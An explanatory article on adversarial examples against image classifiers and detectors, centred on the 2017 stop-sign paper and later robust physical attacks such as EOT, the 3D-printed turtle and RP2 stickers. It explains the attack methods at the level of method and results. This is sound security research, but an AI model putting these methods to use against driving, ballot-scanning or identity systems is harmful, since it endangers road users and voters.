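# Can adversarial attacks be reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact? The argument and its critics

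## What is an adversarial example, and when does it count as a practical threat?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a person usually still reads it correctly. The change is called the perturbation. Most of the research concerns images, and most of the early research concerns classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image.

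The term "adversarial example" dates from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They altered photographs by amounts the eye could hardly detect, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the period, labelled them "ostrich". Random noise is much less effective. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the figures barely readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while calculated perturbations roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. The idea is older than the term, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists early instances from 1988 and work from 2004 on fooling spam filters.

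Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether adversarial examples matter outside the laboratory. That year, four researchers at the University of Illinois filmed altered stop signs from a moving car, then suggested that adversarial examples might prove a curiosity with little practical impact if no pattern worked under most viewing conditions. In *Beyond stop signs*, Mahmood, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) concede that the standard demonstrations remain largely academic, but think this has made the attacks too easy to dismiss.

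### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method. Developers train a network with a cost function J, a number that rises as the output moves away from the right label, and they adjust the network's weights to bring J down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to push J up. The gradient of J with respect to the image, written ∇J, gives for every pixel the direction and steepness of the effect: whether brightening that pixel would raise the cost or lower it, and by how much. The method keeps only the direction:

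X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J)

Each pixel's value changes by the same small amount ε. It increases if brightening the pixel would raise the model's loss and decreases if brightening would lower the loss. The calculation takes one run of backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in training.

Small changes to many pixels can add up to change a linear classifier's output. Suppose the classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "stop sign" when the total is above zero. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and a clean picture of a stop sign scores +3. The attacker darkens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01, a shift of two or three steps on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005,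 so all 10,000 together lower it by 5, from +3 to −2, and the classifier no longer outputs "stop sign".

On a picture of only 100 pixels, the same trick would move the score by 0.05. Random shifts of the same size on the large picture would also typically move the score by only 0.05, because most of them cancel out. In general, the trick changes the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so a model with enough inputs is vulnerable to changes that are individually negligible.

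Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits readable. On a deep network, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to make the network classify a panda as a gibbon. The method works on deep networks whether or not linearity is the reason they fail, which is less clear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents measurements in which the path from a clean image to its adversarial version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption behind the linearity explanation.

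### What the attacker knows and can change

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs to the target and look at the outputs, or build the attack on a substitute model. A substitute is useful because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an example built on one model also works against a different one. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this at the outset. Among their six small digit classifiers, the error rate on examples built for another model ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

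*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) turned transfer into an attack procedure. The attacker collects a few suitable inputs, for instance ten pictures of each digit, sends them to the target and records the labels. The attacker trains a substitute model on these pairs, then uses its gradients to shift the inputs in the directions that change its output fastest. The target labels these new inputs, and the attacker retrains the substitute with them. After a few rounds, the substitute's boundaries between labels are in much the same places as the target's. The attacker then builds white-box adversarial examples on the substitute and submits them to the target.

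A model hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of these examples. Models hosted by Amazon and Google mislabelled 96.19% and 88.94%, and Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) report in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that those two attacks took 800 queries. The services had trained these models for the researchers' own accounts, so the figures are weak evidence of how well such attacks would work against a product in use whose owner watches for odd queries.

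A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised much of the literature on defences for neglecting what real attackers can change. Many papers assumed that the altered input had to look like the original. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter doesn't face that constraint, because the viewers want the stream to get through and will tolerate a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues therefore define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however obvious the change.

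### From a file to an object

The attacks so far assume that the attacker can give the model a file directly. A car's computer gets its images from the car's own camera, so an outsider has to alter something in front of the lens. The result is a physical adversarial example. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) treats digital attacks as the basis for physical ones, but the attacker can't control individual pixels in a physical attack, because printers shift colours, lenses blur the image, and the pattern shrinks and slants with distance and angle.

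Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested whether perturbations could survive being printed and photographed. They built white-box attacks against Inception v3, a classifier trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and made no allowance for the camera in the attacks. For each attack they picked 102 images at random, printed the clean and adversarial versions on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone. QR codes in the corners of each sheet let software locate the page, correct its perspective and crop out each picture for the classifier.

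Besides the fast method, they tried iterative attacks, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. One of these pushes the image towards the label the classifier rates least likely. In the table, ε is on the 0–255 pixel scale, and the last column gives the share of successful digital attacks that no longer worked after the image was printed and photographed.

| Attack | Accuracy, clean photos | Accuracy, adversarial files | Accuracy, adversarial photos | Attacks undone |
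|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ε = 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast, ε = 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely label, ε = 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
| Least likely label, ε = 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

The cruder attack, the fast method, worked almost as well after the images were printed and photographed. The least-likely-label attack was close to perfect on digital files but mostly failed on the photographs, which Kurakin and colleagues attribute to its reliance on fine adjustments between pixels that the camera destroys. An attacker who could choose the picture would do even better with the fast method. On images where the digital attack had already succeeded with high confidence, the classifier's accuracy on the photographs was 5.1% at ε = 16. The group also showed printed pictures to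 a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled some of them, including one of a washer. This demonstrated black-box transfer through a camera, but the group did not measure a success rate.

This result made physical attacks look feasible, but the test conditions were easy. The photographers did not control angle or distance carefully, but they worked in normal indoor light, close enough for the corner codes to be legible, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the page. The software then removed most of the remaining slant. The experiment therefore tested printing and optics but hardly tested changes in viewpoint, which the Illinois group later varied with its stop signs. The classifier also did not have to locate an object in a scene, as a detector must.

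Even when the view is fixed, an attack's success on digital files can be a poor predictor of its success in print. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed 144,000 adversarial images of the bubbles that American voters fill in on paper ballots, then scanned them, which kept distance, angle and light constant. Against a network called VGG-16, one attack that spreads small changes over the whole image cut accuracy to 0% on files but left it at 100% on paper. Part of this protection may have come from a denoising step that the researchers applied to every scan. An attack with a sparser pattern of changes still cut VGG-16's accuracy on paper to 71%. Against another network, CaiT, the first kind of attack was weaker on files, where accuracy was 50%, but it also worked on paper, where accuracy was 54%.

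### Wrong label, wrong action, actual harm

Kurakin and colleagues measured model-level success, which means the model's output is wrong on the attacked input. System-level success means the whole product does the wrong thing, even with its tracking, memory, other sensors and human checks in place. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three complete driving programs in a simulator and found cases where a patch caused errors in the neural network's output but other parts of the program overrode that output. Two of the programs, for example, compare the network's planned path with the next GPS target and steer by GPS when the two differ too much.

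For this reason, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) proposes judging attacks by outcomes such as collision rates. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss its object more than 70% of the time but did not affect the driving. A survey of camera surveillance, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), likewise treats the whole pipeline as the system to test.

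Actual harm to people outside the laboratory is a further step. In the ballot attack, making a classifier count a blank bubble as a vote is a model-level success, but to change the result, the attacker must also compromise a ballot printer and reach enough voters. Kamal and colleagues derive a formula for the share of ballots that must be altered. In a large electorate it is roughly Δ/(1 + Δ − p), where p is the rival's share of the ballots and Δ is the rival's lead. A rival with 50% and a one-point lead would lose if about 2% of ballots carried the perturbation, provided that every altered bubble registered as a vote and officials threw out ballots with two marks. A hand count of the same ballots could still expose the fraud, because the altered bubbles look blank to a person.

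Cruder attacks have caused documented harm. According to NIST, the face-recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, by people who used masks, deepfakes or pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In a later case, federal prosecutors said a New Jersey man had worn wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These are adversarial examples in the broad sense that Gilmer and colleagues prefer, but none required a gradient, and they do not show that the calculated perturbations of the research literature are a practical threat.

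For those, the distance between a wrong label and real damage depends on the setting, and in particular on four questions.

1. Who controls the input? A customer of a hosted classifier can upload any file at all. Someone with a printed sticker controls part of one object, and has no say over the camera or the weather.
2. How much does the view vary? It hardly varies in a ballot scanner. For a car approaching a sign it changes with every frame, and a single fixed pattern has to work across most of them.
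3. What chances does the system have to correct itself? A later frame, a second sensor or a human reviewer can cancel one wrong output, but only if the designers gave it the power to do so.
4. Does the attacker have a cheaper way? Gilmer and colleagues treat an easier route to the same goal, one that needs no labelling error, as a sign that research on adversarial examples may be missing something important about that system's security.

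## What did the 2017 stop-sign paper claim, and what did it measure?

Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth posted the stop-sign paper in July 2017, a year after Kurakin and colleagues had shown that some perturbations survive a printer and a phone camera. The Illinois group thought such experiments ignored the crucial fact that a camera can view a physical object from different distances and angles, so it tested altered signs on YOLO, a detector fast enough to run on live video. The group first photographed small prints at fixed distances, then drove a car towards larger ones.

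### The argument

The group's reasoning has four steps.

1. A camera on a moving car sees a sign at many sizes and from many angles.
2. A perturbation fools the detector from only some of those positions. The camera has a fixed resolution, so the fine detail of the pattern blurs as the sign gets smaller in the picture.
3. The car doesn't have to act on a single frame. Its control system can hold a rolling majority vote, which means that it keeps the results from the most recent frames and acts on the commonest one.
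4. Attacks are weaker at a distance, so the vote starts with many correct frames, and these outweigh the few wrong ones that come later.

If all this holds, the car recognises the stop sign and the altered sign is not a serious danger.

A moving camera sees a sign from many positions. The group's experiments bear on whether perturbations fail from most of those positions and whether they weaken with distance. The group also wrote that a simple voting algorithm should be enough, but reported no test of one.

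The paper's title states that there is "NO Need to Worry" about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles. In the milder conclusion, the authors call their experiment preliminary and write that we "might not need to worry" in many real circumstances. Their claim about a curiosity is more cautious still, because it depends on whether anyone could construct examples that are adversarial under many or most viewing conditions. If someone could, the authors expected the construction to reveal a good deal about how deep networks represent patterns. If no one could, they saw a good prospect that adversarial examples could be "reduced to a curiosity with little practical impact".

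The experiments could not settle that condition, because it covers every pattern anyone might construct and the group tried only three existing methods. The sentence also goes beyond the evidence by referring to adversarial examples in general. Even a proof that no pattern works on a moving camera would not cover hosted classifiers or ballot scanners, where the view hardly varies.

In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) described its authors' July result more modestly, as a report of their difficulties in making such signs.

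### Photographs from half a metre and a metre and a half

The group altered 180 photographs of stop signs with three attack methods, including the fast gradient sign method and an iterative one. Some attacks targeted a classifier and others targeted YOLO. The perturbations had an ε of 51 on the 255-step pixel scale, a fifth of the full range. This was more than three times the largest value in the images that Kurakin's group printed, and it favoured the attacker. The stop-sign group wrote that smaller perturbations had done even worse in the physical world, but it did not publish those results.

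They printed the clean and altered pictures on A4 paper, photographed the sheets from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, and ran YOLO on the photographs. To measure how many attacks had failed along the way, they used Kurakin and colleagues' destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that printing and photographing undo:

d = (clean file right, altered file wrong, photographed altered picture right) ÷ (clean file right, altered file wrong)

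Each bracket is a number of pictures. If the attack works on 100 files and the model recognises 32 of them again from the photographs, d is 32%. The higher d is, the less often the attack still works after the pictures are photographed.

The iterative attack on the detector gave these results:

| Distance | Clean signs detected | Altered signs detected | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 65% | 29% | 32% |
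| 1.5 m | 28% | 27% | 86% |

The last column shows that about a third of the attacks failed at half a metre and most failed a metre further back. The failure rate rose because YOLO got worse at detecting clean signs, finding 65% of them from close up but only 28% from further away. It found altered signs about equally often at both distances (29% and 27%), so the column supports the group's case less strongly than it appears to.

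The destruction rate hides this. The 86% must be a share of some smaller set than all the altered signs, because YOLO found only 27% of those. The figures are consistent if that set contains only signs whose clean print YOLO also detected from the same distance, and if the attack had worked on nearly all the files. Out of every 100 signs, the set would then contain 65 at half a metre, and 32% of 65 is about 21. At a metre and a half it would contain 28, and 86% of 28 is about 24. On this reading, the number of altered signs that YOLO recovered rose only from 21 to 24, while the number it was divided by fell by more than half.

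There is probably also a selection effect. The signs that YOLO could still find from 1.5 m were likely the largest and clearest in the original photographs, and such signs may resist an attack at any distance. The authors published an example in which YOLO detected every sign from 0.5 m and none from 1.5 m, whether clean or altered, and they noted that it struggles with small signs in either case. The experiment was therefore a poor test of the perturbation at 1.5 m, because YOLO detected few signs at that distance even without an attack.

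The distances are also hard to translate to a road. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, and a standard American stop sign is about 76 cm wide. A printed sign that filled the width of the sheet would look as large from 0.5 m as a real one does from about 1.8 m, and as large from 1.5 m as a real one does from about 5.4 m. If the printed sign filled only half the width, the equivalent road distances would double. Either way, tests on the prints provide little evidence about the tens of metres over which a car has to notice a sign and start to brake.

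One of the attacks on the classifier was more effective from 1.5 m than from 0.5 m, which went against the group's argument. The group thought this was probably because attacks on the classifier produced generally coarser patterns, which a camera can still make out from further away. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that fading with distance is a property of fine patterns, not of adversarial examples in general. The voting scheme needs attacks to be weaker at a distance so that the early frames are correct, and an attacker could remove that advantage by using coarse patterns.

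### The drive

For the road test, the group printed two stop signs and their adversarial versions, eight images in all, on two posters of 34 by 44 inches and cut them out. They printed another sign and its adversarial versions on two more posters of the same size. They attached the prints one at a time to a real stop sign and drove a Lincoln MKZ towards it several times with different prints. A Logitech webcam on the windscreen recorded two frames a second and was connected to a server in the car that ran YOLO.

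YOLO rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one run it labelled an altered sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. The authors attributed this to low resolution and the detector's ordinary errors. Otherwise, YOLO detected the altered prints about as well as the clean ones. This comparison is the experiment's best feature because it separates the effect of the perturbation from the effect of hanging a paper sign on a post.

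It is less clear why the attack failed. YOLO first detected the real sign, which was larger, sharper and more reflective, from farther away than any of the prints, clean or altered. The authors also wrote that the camera had not been close enough to pick up the perturbation. If that is right, the drive showed that the patterns were too fine for a webcam at that range, not that a change of viewpoint spoils a pattern the camera can see, which is what the argument needs. An attacker can deal with poor resolution by making the pattern coarser, but a changing viewpoint requires a pattern that works from many positions.

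Two frames a second is also a sparse record. At 30 km/h, a car moves about 4.2 m between frames, so the last 25 m before the sign yield only six frames. If two of those were misclassified, a third of the approach would be wrong, and a vote across the frames would still be correct, but only by a small margin.

The evidence on angles was weaker. The group put a clean sign and a version altered by the fast method on a poster, and YOLO recognised both from distances between 20 cm and 2 m. But at around 20 cm, one camera angle consistently led it to label the altered sign a toilet while it still recognised the clean one. The authors inferred that the angle matters and that a car, which sees a sign from changing angles, would recognise it in some frames. They called the experiment simple and said that the hypothesis needed a comprehensive one. A car's camera never gets within 20 cm of a stop sign,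 so this result is better evidence of how fragile the perturbation was than of what would happen on the road.

### When a majority vote helps

Voting over frames improves on a single frame under two conditions. The detector must be right more often than wrong in each frame, and its errors must be at least partly independent. Suppose that it recognises a sign with probability p in every frame, independently, and that the car takes a vote over nine frames. The vote succeeds when at least five frames are right, which has the probability

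P = Σ C(9, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(9−k), summed over k = 5, …, 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of nine. For p = 0.65, the share of clean signs that YOLO detected from half a metre, P is about 83%. For p = 0.29, the share of altered signs, P is about 9%. The vote makes the detector better on clean signs and much worse on altered ones.

These percentages are only an illustration, because they treat a share of different signs as if it were the chance of success in each frame of one approach. But they show that voting protects the car from an attack that works in a minority of frames and helps an attack that works in most of them. Voting also fails with clean signs that are too far away, since a detector that finds 28% of them will miss more often than it detects. The authors allowed for this by starting the vote only when the car is within the detector's range.

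Independence is the weaker of the two conditions, even without an attack. In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), Groß, Kläs and colleagues applied a majority vote to series of ten pictures taken as a car approached a German road sign, with simulated rain, haze, darkness, dirt and similar defects added. The classifier was wrong on 7.89% of single pictures. With voting, the average error over the series fell to 5.57%, and the error after the tenth picture was 3.69%.

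This very simple method brings a real improvement, as the Illinois group expected, but a far smaller one than it would if the errors were independent. If each picture had a separate 7.89% chance of error, a vote over ten would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Groß and colleagues attribute the difference to conditions that stay constant or change slowly during an approach, such as dirt on the lens, and that cause the same mistake repeatedly.

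A pattern printed on the sign is such a condition, since it is there in every frame. The Illinois authors took several photographs in each setting to tell detector errors, which they found quite random, from adversarial effects, which they found quite consistent. This difference is also a reason to doubt the vote, which is good at removing random errors but not consistent ones. The vote's reliability then depends on whether a pattern can stay effective through most of an approach.

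The group's patterns did not, but later attacks have come much closer. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) used infrared light to alter a sign's appearance to the camera, and reported success rates between 79.8% and 98% when driving towards the sign from 30 m at up to 30 km/h. Even so, according to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), many safety designs for automated driving still assume that perception mistakes are short-lived and that filtering over time can handle them. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) directly tested this assumption on three driving models that combine vision with language. Adversarial patches, which are printed or displayed patterns covering part of a scene, caused errors that lasted between 6.2 and 7.8 consecutive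 frames on average. A rule that waits for three to five frames to agree would accept an error of that length.

Driving systems commonly track each object from frame to frame, which is more elaborate than taking a majority vote. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) cites recommended settings under which a system running at 30 frames a second drops an object only after 60 frames without a detection. For a sign the car has already noticed, tracking is therefore more forgiving of missed detections than a majority vote, which also supports the Illinois group's conclusion. Tracking helps less when the detector misses a sign from the start, because the same settings require about six frames of steady detection before tracking begins.

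### Attacks made for a single view

Earlier research had given the group good reason to expect that a change of view would break a perturbation. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) attacked three image classifiers with the smallest perturbations that would fool them, then cropped or shifted the altered pictures and classified them again. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the classifier's top five. The attack reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%, and cropping the picture to the object brought it back to 78.0%. In a second test, they cropped the pictures before attacking them, and a small random shift then raised accuracy from 1.8% to 76.8%.

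Their explanation fits the stop-sign argument well. Close to a picture x of an object that the network recognises, the network behaves roughly like a linear classifier with weights w. After a crop or shift T, the score of a picture with perturbation δ is therefore roughly the sum of two parts:

score ≈ w·T(x) + w·T(δ)

The first part comes from the object and stays high because the network was trained on objects of many sizes in many positions. The second comes from the perturbation. The network was not trained on perturbations in this way, so this part shrinks when the pattern moves, and the network outputs the correct label again.

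Kurakin and colleagues found something similar when they simulated separate parts of the photographic process. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with the fast and basic iterative methods. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80% or 90% of iterative attacks.

Both sets of results have limits that matter for a road sign. Luo and colleagues used perturbations only just large enough to work, and found that cropping gave less protection as the perturbation grew. To succeed after a crop, a perturbation had to be about five to eight times larger, which rules out a subtle attack but not a conspicuous sticker. They could also calculate a perturbation that worked on a cropped picture, but it failed when they chose a different crop. Each of their attacks was made for a single view, so the defender could always defeat it by changing the view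 afterwards.

The Illinois group's attacks had the same weakness, since none was designed for a changing view. The group admitted that its attack on YOLO was also poorly aimed. YOLO divides a picture into a grid and estimates, for each cell, the coordinates of boxes, how likely each box is to contain an object, and how likely each label is. The attack tried to disturb all of these numbers at once. Most of them don't affect whether the detector reports a stop sign, so much of the perturbation was wasted. The group planned to attack only the confidence in the stop-sign label in future work, and conceded that its altered signs may have been relatively weak.

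This limits what the failure on the road can prove. Kurakin and colleagues had described their own success rates as a lower bound on what an attack designed for the camera could achieve, and the same is true of the stop-sign results. The experiments are decent evidence that perturbations calculated for one fixed picture do not keep working as a car approaches, but weak evidence about patterns designed to work throughout the approach.

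Other researchers made both points within days. Ian Goodfellow, then at Google, told Quartz that on the paper's own results the adversarial examples "do clearly interfere" with the stop-sign detector. He was plainly right about the prints photographed from half a metre, where the perturbation cut detection from 65% to 29%. The effect is harder to see in the drive, where clean and altered signs gave similar results. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University agreed with Goodfellow and added that a more sophisticated attacker would probably use a pattern designed to work at different angles. OpenAI had already produced such a pattern for a classifier, using a picture of a cat. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) presented it as a challenge to the Illinois claim.

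Forsyth did not defend the paper's title, and told Quartz that "the correct conclusion is 'more research is needed.'" He said the group had examined a small question, whether traditional, straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars, and that this was only a first step in finding out how they behave outside the laboratory.

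## Can one pattern fool a classifier from many distances and angles?

The Illinois group had calculated each pattern for a single fixed picture. On 17 July 2017, the week after the group's claim, OpenAI answered that an attacker could calculate one pattern for many views at once.

Athalye began by confirming that ordinary perturbations are fragile. An altered picture of a tabby cat made Inception v3, the classifier from Kurakin's printing experiment, output "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 made "tabby cat" the top label again. Inception v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so this enlargement adds about 0.6 of a pixel to the width.

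Athalye then searched for a picture that would fool the classifier after any random change of size. Athalye added random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes to the search, and found a single picture that kept its wrong label under all of them. The final test used new random transformations, so the attack did not depend on a known list of views.

### Expectation over transformation

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) named the method expectation over transformation (EOT). An expectation is an average over chance outcomes, which here are the views. The attacker proceeds as follows.

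1. Choose a distribution of transformations, which is a list of the things that may happen to the picture before it reaches the model, with a range for each. Rotation might vary by up to 20° either way, for instance.
2. Draw a few transformations at random and apply each one to the current version of the altered picture.
3. For each transformed copy, compute the gradient of the model's output with respect to the pixels of the untransformed picture, and average these gradients.
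4. Move the pixels a small step in the averaged direction, while limiting how far the picture may drift from the original.
5. Repeat with new random draws until the attack works on most of them.

The first version of the paper limited the drift by capping every pixel's change at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 2018 version by Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used a penalty for visible change. The attacker looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

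E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

The original picture is x, the attacker's chosen wrong label is y, and t is a random transformation. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model assigns to y for the transformed picture. The distance d measures how different two pictures are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for visible change. Both averages use the same distribution of transformations. The penalty depends on the difference between transformed pictures because the attacker repaints the surface of a solid object, but people and cameras see only particular views of it.

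The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so averaging the gradients from a few random views gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient for the whole distribution of views.

The logarithm also helps the attacker. Raising P from 0.90 to 0.99 in a view where the attack already works adds only about 0.1 to the objective, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.10 in a view where the attack fails adds 2.3. The search therefore concentrates mostly on views that the classifier still gets right.

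A toy example with three viewing distances, 5 m, 15 m and 30 m, shows how averaging changes the pattern. Suppose a linear classifier gives a clean stop sign a score of +6 from each distance and outputs "stop sign" whenever the score is above zero. The attacker has ten units of paint to use for fine speckle or broad blotches. One unit of speckle lowers the score by 1.5 from 5 m and by 0.3 from 15 m, but has no effect from 30 m because the camera blurs it away. One unit of blotches lowers the score by 0.9 from 5 m, 0.8 from 15 m and 0.7 from 30 m.

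| Distance | Clean sign | Ten units of speckle | Ten units of blotches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | +6 | −9 | −3 |
| 15 m | +6 | +3 | −2 |
| 30 m | +6 | +6 | −1 |

An attacker who considers only the view from 5 m will choose speckle, because a unit of speckle lowers the score by 1.5 at that distance and a unit of blotches by only 0.9. The resulting sign fools the classifier only from close up, much like the Illinois group's prints. Averaged over the three distances, a unit of speckle lowers the score by 0.6 and a unit of blotches by 0.8, so an attacker using EOT will choose blotches. The attack is then weaker at 5 m but works at all three distances.

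Athalye and Sutskever altered a picture of a cat so that Inception v3 would label it an oil filter, then tested it at zoom levels from 1 to 5. An ordinary iterative attack worked only at a zoom of 1. An attack designed for five fixed zoom levels at once worked at those levels but failed between them, so preparing for a short list of views is not enough. Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), which drew zoom levels at random from the whole range, produced a picture that worked throughout.

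An attacker can use the same averaging to defeat random cropping or resizing of each picture before classification, a defence that Luo and colleagues' results had made attractive. The attacker only has to include these random changes in the distribution they average over.

### From flat pictures to a printed turtle

The 2018 version measured how often EOT succeeds. For 1,000 flat pictures, the transformations resized the picture by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, turned it by up to 22.5° either way, moved it anywhere in the frame, added some noise and changed the brightness slightly. On average, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label to 96.4% of the random views of a picture. For 200 simulated solid objects, which the software could turn in any direction, the average was 83.4%.

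The researchers then made two of these objects, a turtle and a baseball, with a colour 3D printer and photographed each one 100 times while they walked around it and moved it up and down. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. These counts include only the label that the attackers wanted, and the classifier was also wrong in most of the other photographs. After "rifle", its most common labels for the turtle were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle".

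The 3D printer reproduced colours badly, which was a serious obstacle. Athalye and colleagues treated the colour error as one more random transformation rather than trying to correct it. They let overall brightness vary from half to double and each colour channel vary by 30%, and used EOT to find a pattern that tolerated the error.

The turtle is good evidence that one pattern can fool a classifier across changes in angle and lighting, but much weaker evidence for changes in distance. In the simulations used to design it, the camera's distance varied by only 20%, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas a road sign looks six times as wide from 5 m away as from 30 m. EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the distribution the attacker chose, so a pattern that works from as many angles as the turtle might still fail as a car approaches.

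### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) tested attacks on full-sized road signs from different distances in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), also averages over many views, but takes some of them from real photographs of signs at different distances and angles and in different light. The researchers argued that simulated changes alone could miss some physical effects. The method also penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

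An attacker cannot repaint the background, so a mask confines the changes to chosen parts of the sign. To place the mask, the researchers first optimised changes across the whole sign, with a penalty that favoured a few concentrated changes, and so found where the classifier was most sensitive. They then recalculated the pattern for those areas only, in shapes that resemble graffiti. Drivers are used to seeing graffiti on signs, so such stickers can be plainly visible without arousing suspicion.

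The group attacked two small classifiers it had built. One recognised 17 kinds of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other recognised German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones, and was 95.7% accurate. Most of the attacks aimed to turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign. In the stationary tests, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions between 1.5 m and 12 m away, at angles of up to 60°. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone from a car that started about 76 m away and drove at up to 32 km/h, then cropped the sign by hand from every tenth frame and classified it.

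| Pattern on the stop sign | Classifier | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign, subtle changes | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American signs | 66.7% | No result given |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

An attack counted as a success only if the classifier output the exact speed limit the attackers had chosen. The American classifier recognised the clean sign in every frame of the comparison drive, so the stickers caused its errors.

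The stickers failed only at shorter distances, whereas the Illinois group's voting scheme relies on attacks being weaker at a distance. The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all within about 3 m of the sign, and worked every time from 4.6 m to 12 m. The art stickers on the German classifier failed in three positions, all within 4.6 m. Broad black and white blocks remain visible to a camera at these distances, as the Illinois group's remark about coarse patterns implied. There is less evidence on angles, because the photographs from beyond 6.1 m were all taken straight on.

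A majority vote across frames would probably not have corrected the error either, since the stickers fooled the classifier in most frames, though Eykholt and colleagues did not test this. If the correctly classified frames came in a row, a vote over the last few frames could have briefly identified the sign, and a car that stored that result might still have stopped.

For classifiers, these experiments refute the suggestion that no pattern can work under most viewing conditions. The Illinois authors had expected such a pattern to reveal something about deep networks, but finding one took little new understanding. EOT uses the same gradients as earlier attacks and averages them over more pictures. That makes the result worse for defenders, because anyone who can run an ordinary white-box attack can also run this one.

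### The price of a wider range

A pattern that works from many distances and angles requires a larger change to the object. In the toy example, just over 4 units of speckle are enough to fool the classifier from 5 m, but fooling it from all three distances takes about 8.6 units of blotches. Athalye and colleagues found the same relationship in practice. A pattern that must survive shifts and resizing as well as rotation of up to 30° needs a larger change than one that must survive only the rotation, and solid objects generally need larger changes than flat pictures. If the range of transformations is too wide, no pattern will work. In the extreme case, where a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, nothing the attacker did would reach the model.

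In *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022) point out that a physical perturbation must also be strong enough for a camera's sensor to register, whereas a digital one can be imperceptible. They say that the aims of fooling the model, escaping human notice and surviving changes in conditions conflict, and that existing attacks usually compromise between them.

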